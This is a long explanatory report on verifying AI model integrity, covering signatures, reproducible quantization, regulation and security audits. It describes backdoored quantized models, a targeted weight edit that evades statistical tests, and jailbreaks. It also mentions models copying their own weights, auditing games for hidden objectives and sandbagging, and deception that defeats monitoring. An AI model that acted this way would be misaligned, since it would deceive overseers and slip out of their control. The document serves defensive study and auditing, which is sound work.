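Outside researchers caught the TanStack attack by looking at the packages, and they spotted the malware within about 20 minutes. TanStack acknowledged that this could have taken much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests. Because the researchers found it so quickly, waiting before installing new versions would have protected users. OpenAI was already introducing such a delay, but the two affected devices did not have it yet.

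These were ordinary software packages, not model weights. But if a company's automated training system signs its models, an attacker inside that system could likewise change the weights before they are signed. AI companies also depend on a lot of ordinary software. Cesarano and Monperrus count 11,508 indirect dependencies in a typical collection of 48 open-source projects used to build AI systems. They also describe how, in early 2026, attackers compromised the build system of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to AI models, and used it to publish a version that stole cloud credentials.

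### Attacks with a genuine model

In attacks like the Claude campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the victims never handle the model's files, so they have no signature to check. Signatures also can't stop someone from downloading an open-weight model and retraining it to help with hacking. The retrained model would no longer match its maker's signature, but only the attacker would be able to notice. Sharif's proposal to sign each of a model's answers has a similar limitation, because an attacker could remove the signature before using the answer in a fraudulent email.

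### Converted copies

People who run open-weight models on their own computers often use a quantized (compressed) copy, usually made by a third party, instead of the files the developer released. The developer's signature covers only the original files, so IBM's signature on a Granite model, for example, doesn't cover a quantized copy made by someone else.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, an October 2026 paper by Wei-Liang Liu and Cheng-Yen Tsai, examines whether outsiders could verify such copies by repeating the conversion. If they got a bit-for-bit identical file, they would know that the copy came from the original without having to trust whoever made it. This already works for much ordinary software. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, has made over 96% of its packages reproducible this way.

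Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, and found 198 that contained model weights. They looked for four things needed to repeat each conversion:

- the original weights
- the version of the conversion software
- any calibration data (measurements of which weights matter most, used to decide where to keep more precision)
- the build environment, such as the type of processor and the settings used to compile the conversion software

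None of the 198 repositories provided all four. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so every repository failed that part of the test unless the publisher described the environment elsewhere. None did so in full, though 19 gave the version of the conversion software in their descriptions. By a generous count, 148 repositories lacked only the record of the software version and build environment. These failures do not mean that anyone had tampered with the models or that the conversions were impossible to repeat. Liu and Tsai showed that someone could reproduce at least three of them by guessing the build environment.

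They then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories, all by one publisher that discloses more than most. Using only the descriptions, they could reproduce one. After they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven on x86, the type of processor in most PCs, and five on an Apple computer with an ARM processor. The file they couldn't reproduce on x86 came from an older version of the software, and none of the six configurations they tried matched it.

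The first missing setting was the recipe, which specifies how precisely to store each part of the model. The publisher had changed the standard recipe for some models without saying so in the description. The second was how the computer rounds numbers. To calculate a × b + c, some processors round only at the end, while others also round after the multiplication, so the results can differ very slightly. During quantization, this difference occasionally changes how the software scales a block of weights, and therefore which values it stores.

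Turning off the single-rounding shortcut made the output identical on both types of computer for all four compression formats in the main test. Liu and Tsai checked whether this made the model worse by measuring perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text (lower is better). It rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They measured perplexity for only one small model in one format, but a large loss of quality elsewhere seems unlikely because the setting changes so little. As of September 2026, llama.cpp, the main conversion program, still did not turn the shortcut off by default.

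Publishers would also have to share their calibration data. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one publisher's data from the same text and got slightly different numbers. When they used these numbers in the conversion, 141 of the model's 335 tensors (its separate tables of weights) came out different.

#### Why small differences matter

Without a record of the environment used to convert a model, a verifier who gets a slightly different file can't tell whether rounding or tampering caused the difference. Liu and Tsai tested whether statistics could distinguish the two. Honest conversions on different computers differed in few weights, and mostly by tiny amounts, so large-scale tampering stood out. But a test loose enough to accept the differences between the environments they studied would also let an attacker change about two million of a model's 1.1 billion 4-bit weights by one small step each.

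A targeted attack needed far fewer changes. By editing the weights for a single word, Liu and Tsai made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistical tests detected it. A second attempt with another sentence also worked, but a third failed. One part of Sharif's scheme records how much quantization changes each layer, but edits like these could stay within the permitted range. If everyone's conversion gives the same output, comparing hashes would reveal even one changed weight.

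#### Why signing the copy isn't enough

The person who makes the quantized copy could sign it, but the signature would show only who made it. A dishonest converter could add a backdoor and still sign the result with a valid signature. The original developer's signature would also be valid, but for different files, and the two signatures together don't show that the quantized files came from the originals. To check that, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

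Liu and Tsai therefore propose that converters sign a list of everything they used, including the recipe, calibration data and build environment. Independent volunteers or organisations would repeat the conversion and post the results in a public log, so ordinary users wouldn't have to repeat it themselves. It would be simpler for developers to make and sign their own quantized copies. Users would still have to trust the developer to convert the model honestly, but they already trust the developer for the original.

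Neither solution helps if the original model is malicious. Other researchers have shown that a developer can prepare a model that behaves normally until someone quantizes it. Someone who converts it honestly then produces the harmful model, and anyone who repeats the conversion gets the same file.

#### Checking a random sample

A verifier might save work by checking only a random sample of a model's parts. This is likely to catch an attacker who has changed many parts, but likely to miss one who has changed only a few.

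If a model is divided into 1,000 units and an attacker alters 10 of them, a verifier that checks 258 units leaves 742 unchecked. The chance that the first altered unit is unchecked is 742/1,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 741/999, and so on down to 733/991 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a chance of about 0.0498 that the verifier misses every altered unit, so it has just over a 95% chance of finding at least one. Checking 257 units would give a chance just under 95%.

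If the attacker had altered 100 units, checking 29 would be enough for the same confidence. With only one altered unit, the verifier would have to check 950.

Liu and Tsai calculate that a model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If an attacker altered 100 blocks, a verifier would need to check roughly 810,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the altered ones. The verifier would also have to download all 14 GB of the original model to confirm that the inputs were genuine. The "hot" attack changed only one row in a table of weights, so even a large random sample could easily miss it. Liu and Tsai recommend repeating the whole conversion wherever possible.

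## Rules that require hashes, signatures or other integrity checks

As of 5 December 2026, no enacted law appears to require developers to sign their AI models. NVIDIA and IBM do so voluntarily. The EU and China have laws on marking AI-generated images and video, but those marks identify a model's output and don't help verify the model's files.

Some voluntary guidance recommends signing model files, and one European standard calls for publishing their hashes. Most binding laws that cover model files only require a company to protect the integrity of its systems, which means preventing unauthorised changes, and let it decide how. The company could meet such a duty by signing its models or by restricting who can log in to the server.

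### The European standard on hashes

The most specific rule comes from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology. Under provision 5.2.4-1.2 of its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they make available to others. The stated purpose is to let recipients verify that the components are authentic.

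The provision on hashes originated in a voluntary code of practice on AI cybersecurity that the British government published in January 2025. The government took the code to ETSI as the basis for an international standard. ETSI published a first version in April 2025 and on 8 December adopted the European Standard, which still refers to "the voluntary Code" in one definition.

The standard defines a developer as any business or individual that creates or adapts a model. That seems to include volunteers who make quantized copies of other people's models, so they would have to publish hashes too. The provision has little effect on closed models, since their developers never hand over the weights.

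The provision doesn't specify a hash function. With MD5, an old and broken one, a dishonest developer can prepare two different files with the same hash, show the harmless one to reviewers and send the other to users. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

The provision also doesn't specify where developers should publish the hashes, which matters more. A hash shows that a file is authentic only if the recipient knows the hash came from the maker. If a model hub lists a model and its hash on the same page, an attacker who takes over the page can replace the model and post the new file's hash, and every user's check will succeed. The impostor behind the fake Privacy Filter could likewise have published correct hashes for the counterfeit files.

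If users get the hash from OpenAI's own website, an attacker has to break into that site too. Signatures make verification easier because users need to get a trusted copy of the public key only once and can then check every later release with it, whereas they would need to get a new hash from a trusted source for each version.

The standard does not explicitly require recipients to compare hashes. It requires developers, and companies that run AI systems, to have tools to "authenticate" their assets. They must also follow secure supply-chain processes and re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. A company could read "authenticate" as a duty to check hashes, but it could probably comply in other ways.

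#### What "shall" means in a standard

In a standard, "shall" marks what an organisation must do to claim it conforms. A developer that publishes no hashes can't honestly make that claim, but it hasn't broken any law. ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. National adoption doesn't oblige companies to follow the standard.

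The provision becomes binding when a law or contract adopts it. If a hospital's contract required its AI supplier to meet EN 304 223, a supplier that published no hashes would be in breach. The standard encourages such contracts by recommending that companies make sure their outside providers follow it.

EU law offers another route through harmonised standards. Once the European Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. ETSI's harmonised standards normally include an annex linking their clauses to the relevant law. EN 304 223 has no such annex, so following it doesn't seem to give a company this presumption.

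### Guidance in the United States and India

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) goes further than ETSI, but its guidance is voluntary. SP 800-218A, published in July 2024, adds advice on AI to NIST's general guidance on writing secure software. It recommends that developers provide hashes or digital signatures for a model and its components, and that anyone who acquires a model verify its integrity and provenance before using it.

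For a time, the US government used its buying power to make NIST's general software guidance nearly compulsory for its suppliers. A 2022 memorandum told federal agencies to obtain an attestation from software producers. This was a company's formal statement that it followed certain secure-development practices, not a cryptographic signature on the software. The Office of Management and Budget rescinded that policy on 23 January in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). It called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security.

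Agencies may still use the attestation form, and may write contracts that require a supplier to provide a bill of materials on request. They must keep an inventory of their software and set their own rules for judging whether it is secure, so one agency could require signed models while another buys unsigned ones. The criticism of the old policy is partly fair, since a company can sign a form without changing its practices. It applies less to model signatures, because buyers can verify those themselves.

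India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, published guidelines in July 2025 that extend bills of materials to AI systems. For ordinary software, the recommended fields include a hash of each component, which a supplier could also provide for model files. The guidelines are mainly for government bodies, essential services and software exporters. Because the document is technical guidance, a supplier's obligation would usually come from its contract with a buyer.

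### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is binding but less specific about integrity. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess a product's cybersecurity risks and, where relevant, protect its data, programs and settings from changes the user has not authorised. The product must also report corruption.

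The Act also requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities, distribute security updates securely, and normally support a product for at least five years. These requirements don't name hashes or signatures, but in practice a product can hardly detect a forged update without checking a signature or something equivalent. If a phone app update included a new model, the model would probably arrive in a package signed by the app maker.

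Whether the Act covers a model depends on how the model reaches the user:

- **Inside a product.** A model that runs within a phone app or a camera is part of that product.
- **On the product maker's server.** The server software counts as part of the product if the manufacturer is responsible for its design and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. An app that sends recordings to its maker's own model for transcription would be an example.
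- **On another company's server.** A model that the app maker simply rents is probably outside the Act, because the app maker had no responsibility for its design.
- **As a file of weights on its own.** Here the position is unclear. The Act defines software as computer code, whereas weights are numbers that code uses. Many model repositories contain both.

A chatbot that people use only through a website would also generally be outside the Act, unless the site supports a product's functions.

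The Act covers free and open-source software only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, so a volunteer who shares a quantized model without making money from it has no duties as a manufacturer. But a company that builds that copy into a product must take due care that it doesn't compromise the product's security. If the copy has a backdoor, the company is responsible, even though it may have no way of checking where the copy came from. Organisations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties, such as having a cybersecurity policy, and are exempt from fines. Merely hosting software on a public repository doesn't count as supplying it, so the Act puts little pressure on hubs to verify signatures.

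Some open-weight models may not qualify as open source under the Act's definition, which requires openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the software. Several well-known models have licences that restrict who may use them or for what purposes.

The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The integrity and update requirements apply from 11 December 2027. A high-risk AI system that meets them will generally also satisfy the cybersecurity requirements of the EU AI Act.

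### The US defence act for fiscal 2026

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the defence policy law that the US Congress passes every year. The act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, has two sections on AI security that could eventually affect how AI companies protect and verify their models.

#### Section 1512

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to put in place a cybersecurity policy for the AI that the department uses within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The policy must address seven threats, including model tampering, supply-chain attacks and model serialization attacks, in which malicious code hidden in a model file runs when someone loads it. A signature check could help with these three if the attack comes after the maker signs the model.

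It would not protect against the other four, which are data leakage, prompt injection (malicious instructions in text that a model reads), model extraction (copying a model by querying it many times) and jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards).

The policy required by Section 1512 must include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems to protect them from corruption and unauthorised manipulation. The section doesn't mention hashes or signatures, though the Pentagon could choose to require them. The Pentagon also had to report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on how well its AI security practices work, including the risks from models made by companies in "foreign countries of concern".

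#### Section 1513

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering the weights, source code, training data and finished system. Contractors that develop, deploy, store or host this AI for the Pentagon would have to follow the framework, which must address counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering and theft. Signatures would help mainly with counterfeits and tampering.

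The strictest requirements would apply to the most capable systems, which would be protected much like national security systems. The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of the requirements against how much they would slow AI development. As in Section 1512, Congress did not mention hashes or signatures.

The framework would apply to contractors through two existing sets of rules: the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which governs Pentagon contracts, and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme for checking contractors' security. Section 1513 places no new duty on contractors until the Pentagon changes these rules or takes similar action.

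The framework and contract rules under Section 1513 could take years. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that the section sets no deadline for either, only for a progress report to Congress by 16 June. CMMC began with a provision in the NDAA for fiscal 2020, and the Pentagon finalised it only in the autumn of 2025. The law firm still expects the rules to influence security standards well beyond defence, because the Pentagon buys so much.

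The same Act bans the Pentagon from using AI made by DeepSeek or by companies in countries such as China and Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Hashes could help enforce the ban in simple cases by showing that a contractor's model file is identical to one DeepSeek released. A fine-tuned or quantized version would have a different hash, so to find those the Pentagon would need accurate records of which models each one was derived from.

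#### What the Pentagon has done since

As of 5 December 2026, neither the Section 1512 policy nor the Section 1513 framework appears to be public. *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article published in the Washington Examiner in the summer, noted that the June deadline for the first progress report had passed but did not say whether the Pentagon had met it. Such reports go to congressional committees, so the Pentagon may have delivered them without publishing them.

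CMMC, the programme that was supposed to include the AI rules, has stalled. The Pentagon suspended its second phase on 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. That phase, due to begin on 10 November, would have made outside assessments a condition of many contracts. Contractors must still assess themselves under the first phase, as SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) explains. In September officials were still reviewing contractors' comments, according to Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026).

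The Pentagon has issued other documents on AI and security, but these don't seem to fill the gap. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on using AI to write software took effect on 8 September. The department also released a guide to managing cybersecurity risk in AI systems in July 2025, five months before the Act (DoD, 2025).

### Bills on military AI

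The related bills of 2026 mostly concern reporting problems after they happen. U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S.4656) on 2 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. It would apply to companies that provide the Pentagon with frontier models designated by the Secretary of Defense.

These companies would have 72 hours from discovery to report the theft of model weights, poisoned training data or unauthorised changes to a model. The same limit would apply if a model tried to copy its own weights out of the company's systems. They would have seven days to report backdoors, serious vulnerabilities and worrying new behaviour, such as deception. Each report would have to state, as far as the company knew, whether anyone had accessed or altered the weights.

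S.4656 does not require hashing or signing. It would still give contractors a reason to do both, because comparing a model's current hash with its original is an easy way to find out whether someone has altered it. But the 72-hour reporting period starts only when the company discovers the problem, so a company that never checked its weights might never have anything to report.

Two other proposals take a similar approach. The House Armed Services Committee's May draft of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a Pentagon programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Confusingly, it also has sections numbered 1512 and 1513, which cover rapid deployment of AI models and autonomous systems respectively. A bipartisan Senate bill would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors but make its guidance to them voluntary, according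 to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

### Rules for the wider AI industry

Outside defence, the Trump administration has favoured voluntary cooperation. An executive order of 2 June asked officials to design a framework under which developers may give the government early access to frontier models. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the order expressly provides that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing. A duty to sign models would fit poorly with this voluntary approach, even though it would not be a licensing requirement.

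New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage risks. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the framework must cover how the developer uses cybersecurity to prevent the unauthorised transfer or modification of model weights. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois law also imposes a duty to protect unreleased weights.

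These state duties concern weights that the developer holds. A developer could meet them with strict access controls and good monitoring and still publish an open-weight model without a hash or signature. The duties would then not help anyone who downloaded the model from a hub to check its integrity.

### Proposals for compulsory checks before deployment

Some researchers want verification to be a condition of running a model. *Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI* (Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh, 2026) proposes a "verifiable root of trust" that combines cryptographic attestation with software that enforces security policies and keeps checking a model while it runs. The system is meant to catch altered weights and malicious adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour).

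The paper also proposes a score for whether a model is ready to deploy. The score combines practical factors such as speed, cost and regulation, then multiplies the result by Φ, which represents security. For each type of security failure, an organisation measures how serious the problem is (E) and chooses a weight for it (α). It then calculates 1 − αE for each type, sets any negative result to zero, and multiplies the results to get Φ.

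If prompt injections succeeded 20% of the time and α was 2, for example, that factor would be 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. With α at 5, the factor and the whole score would be zero, so one serious enough failure blocks deployment, however fast or cheap the model is.

Each organisation chooses its own α, which weakens the index because a company in a hurry could pick a lower one. Ahi and colleagues present the index as a way to compare systems under stress, not as an estimate of how often real incidents will occur. A tampered model that behaved normally in tests could also get a good score unless the organisation checked the model's files separately, which is presumably why Ahi and colleagues also want cryptographic attestation.

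Ahi and colleagues write that the EU AI Act already mandates cryptographic attestation for high-impact systems, but its articles contain no such requirement.

A compulsory check is technically possible, since Sigstore's Kubernetes tool can already stop a program from starting when a model's signature is invalid. A law would have to specify whose signatures count and how to treat unsigned models. If it banned unsigned models, companies could probably no longer use most of the models on Hugging Face, because few publishers seem to sign theirs. If it let each company sign whatever it downloaded, companies could comply without learning where a model came from. A narrower rule might work better, such as requiring government suppliers to use only models signed by their makers or rebuilt by an independent party.

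The table lists the main instruments as they stood on 5 December 2026.

| Instrument | Who is bound | Duty | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers that claim to follow it | Publish hashes of the model components they share | Voluntary until a law or contract adopts it | Adopted 8 December 2025 |
| UK code of practice | Nobody | Same provision on hashes | Voluntary | January 2025 |
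| NIST SP 800-218A | Nobody | Provide hashes or signatures; verify acquired models | Voluntary | July 2024 |
| US federal software policy | Federal agencies | Keep an inventory and set their own security rules; attestations and bills of materials are optional | Binding on agencies | 23 January 2026 |
| CERT-In guidelines, India | Suppliers whose contracts require them | Keep a bill of materials for AI systems | Guidance | July 2025 |
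| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU | Protect programs and data from unauthorised changes; distribute updates securely | Binding | Reporting since 11 September 2026; integrity and updates from 11 December 2027 |
| NDAA Section 1512 | The Pentagon | Adopt an AI security policy that covers tampering and supply-chain attacks | Binding; no public policy found | Policy due 16 June 2026 |
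| NDAA Section 1513 | The Pentagon, and later its AI contractors | Write a security framework and add it to contract rules | Binding on the Pentagon; not yet on contractors | No deadline for the framework |
| S.4656 | Suppliers of frontier models to the Pentagon | Report theft, tampering or poisoning within 72 hours | Bill in committee | Introduced 2 June 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a framework that covers protecting weights from unauthorised transfer or modification | Binding state law | From 1 January 2027 |

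## How a security audit of a model is carried out

Laws such as the Cyber Resilience Act let companies decide how to protect their products, so someone has to check whether the protection works, through a method such as a security audit. An audit takes weeks or months, while a signature check takes minutes, and much of it depends on the auditor's judgment.

AI companies and auditors have not yet agreed on a standard procedure. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose one in detail in *Frontier AI Auditing*, drawing on financial auditing, aviation and other industries with a longer history of outside checks. Several of them work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in audits becoming common.

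### The five layers of an audit

| Layer | What the auditor examines | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's organisation | Who can approve a release or a copy of the weights; how staff handle incidents | Decision records, incident reports, interview notes |
| The training pipeline and its software | Training data, build systems, outside software, access to the machines | Data records, security scans, logs of model versions |
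| The model files | Where copies of the weights are, who can read them, whether they match the release | Hashes, access lists, results of attempted thefts |
| The model's behaviour | Hacking ability; how well the safeguards resist attempts to bypass them | Test scores, transcripts, working jailbreaks |
| The deployed system | Filters, connected tools, internet access, monitoring | Settings, network tests, results of attacks on the running system |

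Documents show what a company meant to do, so auditors also ask staff what happens in practice. At OpenAI, for example, interviews before the Hugging Face break-in might have shown that one team knew about the agents' messages but managers did not know how significant the messages were.

An auditor can check the training pipeline against some of the criteria in ETSI's standard EN 304 223. The standard requires developers to document where they got public training data and how they used it, and recommends that they record the web address and date of each source. If someone later discovers that attackers had poisoned a website, the developer can check whether it copied the site while it was poisoned. An auditor could pick some training documents at random and ask for their records. ETSI (2026) has also released a security baseline for the computing platforms on which models are trained and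 run.

The *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, have auditors confirm that automated pipelines include controls such as security scans before deployment and logs of model versions. But pipeline records can be misleading, as with the malicious TanStack packages, which had valid attestations from a build system that lacked the isolation it was supposed to have. An auditor can test isolation directly by running a harmless job and checking whether it can affect the next one.

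The difficulty in auditing the model files is finding all the copies. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops. An auditor who checked only the data centre would miss those copies.

Auditors test a model with its safeguards off to see what an attacker could do after getting past them, and with them on to see how hard that is. The results may not carry over to the deployed system, because the same weights can do more harm once someone connects a new tool or relaxes a filter. A model may also refuse harmful requests in a chat but help with them as an agent that works through a long series of steps.

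A good result for one layer can therefore give the wrong impression of the company's overall security. A developer might protect its public service well but leave its weights exposed, so that a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards. An auditor might also examine the best-known product and overlook an internal model with wider permissions. One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an internal research model, which an audit of the public Claude models could have missed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the company as a whole.

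### One audit from start to finish

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) divides a traditional audit into requirements, planning, fieldwork, analysis, reporting and follow-up. An AI audit can follow the same order. Suppose a company sells access to a closed model and hires an auditor to find out whether anyone could steal the weights and whether customers could use the model for hacking.

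An audit starts with agreed criteria, which may come from a law, a standard or the company's own promises. *European Standards and conformity assessment*, from the European standards body CEN, explains that a requirement can be as exact as "at least 300 h watertight" or as general as "safe". AI security criteria tend to be general. EN 304 223, for example, calls for "proportionate protections" where weights could be confidential. The auditor has to turn this into something testable, such as a rule that no employee acting alone can copy the weights.

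What counts as proportionate depends on the threat model, which describes who might attack and how. In this case it includes criminals with a stolen staff password, a dishonest engineer, and customers who try to jailbreak the model. EN 304 223 says threat models should also address attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker works out private training data from a model's answers. Ideally, the auditor writes down the tests and pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust them to fit.

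Next, the company and the auditor sign an access agreement that covers what the auditor may see, how to store it and who settles disputes. Brundage and colleagues want the company to promise not to keep the auditor's test questions or train on them, since the model could otherwise learn the answers. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

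The auditor then reads policies, logs and incident reports, and interviews staff. For example, if the company's policy requires two people to approve every copy of the weights, the auditor picks 30 copies from the logs and asks to see both approvals for each. The auditor should also ask engineers what they do when they need a copy at night and the second approver is asleep.

For the technical tests, the auditor logs in with an ordinary engineer's account and tries to copy a dummy file from the folder that holds the weights. Specialists try to jailbreak the model. They also rerun some of the company's own hacking evaluations to see whether they get similar scores. The tests might show that the safeguards hold up well but that an old backup program can copy the weights without anyone's approval.

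The auditor writes this up as a finding, with the criterion it breaches and the evidence. The company can correct factual errors, and the auditor keeps a record of any objections. After the company removes the backup program's access, the auditor tries to copy the weights again to confirm that the attempt now fails. Someone may have used the program to take the weights earlier, so the auditor should also check the old logs.

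Finally, the lead auditor signs an opinion. Brundage and colleagues want the report to state its scope, anything the auditor left out and why, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and how much confidence readers should have in them. They note that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved results in financial auditing. The company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a version without sensitive details.

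Companies can fix problems before the auditor publishes, which is useful but can make the public summary misleading. In this example, the auditor could truthfully write that the weights are well protected, even though a single program could have copied them until last week. Listing the repaired flaws too would give readers a better idea of how careful the company is.

### Following a policy and being secure

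Checking the 30 approvals showed whether staff followed the company's policy, while trying to copy the files showed whether the weights were secure. The two results can differ. All 30 approvals might have been in order even though the backup program bypassed the rule. A company with poor records might also have excellent security, though an outsider would find that harder to believe.

Policy checks are easier to standardise, so they make up much of the existing guidance. The Cloud Security Alliance has written audit steps for each of the 243 controls in its AI security framework, though its *AICM Auditing Guidelines* describe the steps as a general guide, neither exhaustive nor prescriptive. The edition for companies that train models, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), came out in June. One step in the guidelines for application providers is to verify that the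 company has defined policies for each cloud environment it uses, but a company could pass that step with policies that do little to stop an attacker.

EN 304 223 requires developers to test models for security before release, but it only recommends using independent testers. An auditor could therefore correctly report that a company meets the requirement even if nobody outside the company has tested the model.

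Technical tests are also limited, because a failed attack shows only that the testers did not succeed with the time and tools they had. A policy check can cover things that a short test can't, such as whether the company will notice an intrusion next year. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both, and to judge the company against outside standards as well as its own promises, because a company judged only on its promises could pass by promising very little.

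### What different kinds of access reveal

Auditors with the least access can only send the model queries and read its answers. They can find jailbreaks and many dangerous abilities this way, especially if the company lets them switch off the filters and see the model's written reasoning. Auditors with the weights can also study the calculations inside the model, or retrain a copy to see whether it has abilities it did not show. They can look for poisoned examples if they have the training data, and they can learn from staff and internal records about models or training runs that the company has not mentioned.

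In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how well auditors can find a hidden objective in a model. They trained a language model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Their methods included questioning it, studying its inner workings and searching its training data.

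*AuditBench* (2026), a later comparison of auditing tools, reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. The successful teams' reliance on the data suggests that access to it made a real difference. The other team's failure is weak evidence on its own, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes another such game, in which queries alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

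The experiment is relevant to security because a hidden objective resembles a backdoor. An auditor who can only query the model has to guess the trigger, while one who has the training data may find examples of it there. The result might be too optimistic, because the researchers planted the objective through training and the data was therefore likely to contain clues. A dishonest developer could remove the poisoned examples before sharing the data.

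Deeper access also increases the risk of theft, because attackers could steal the weights from any auditor who can read them. To limit this risk, companies can have auditors work on their premises or on monitored computers. They can also use a sealed computing environment, where the auditor can test the model without taking a copy and the company can't see the auditor's questions. OpenMined, which makes software for this, has tried the approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

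### Yardsticks for security and for audits

#### ETSI's TS 104 216

Two auditors could easily disagree about whether a company's protections are "proportionate". ETSI planned a companion document to EN 304 223, TS 104 216, to explain how to assess AI systems against the standard's provisions. It was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the British trade association techUK. It is unclear whether ETSI has finished it since.

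ETSI took the same approach with internet-connected consumer devices, publishing a short list of baseline requirements and a separate specification for testing them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* quotes the German cybersecurity agency's view that the testing specification makes results comparable. Something similar would help with AI, but testing whether a camera has an easily guessed password is much simpler than testing whether a model resists "adversarial AI attacks", as EN 304 223 requires.

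#### RAND's security levels

The best-known yardstick for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND. Irregular, a firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in its summary of the same title that the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates how feasible each would be for different attackers. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should withstand more capable attackers than the one below. A company at SL1 can keep out amateurs. SL3 should also stop organised cybercriminals and dishonest insiders. SL5 is for a company that is a top target of the most capable states.

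This gives the auditor a much clearer question than "are the weights secure?" In the example above, the backup program would be a serious problem for a company that claimed SL3, because any insider who could run it could take the weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* develops the top level, SL5, into a standard for AI data centres. It claims only that security at this level "could plausibly thwart" such states.

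The levels concern theft, so a company could reach SL5 and still sell a model that helps customers with hacking. They also have little bearing on open-weight models and don't cover the know-how behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five separate levels for that know-how and counts 44 ways to attack it. Listing files and checking who can open them is not enough here, because an employee can give away a training method in a short conversation.

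#### Assurance levels for frontier AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far people can rely on an audit. Their cost estimates are very rough. The last column gives their expectations in January 2026.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model; some documents and interviews | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
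| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training data and logs; interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, records and staff; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
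| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Possibly late 2027 |

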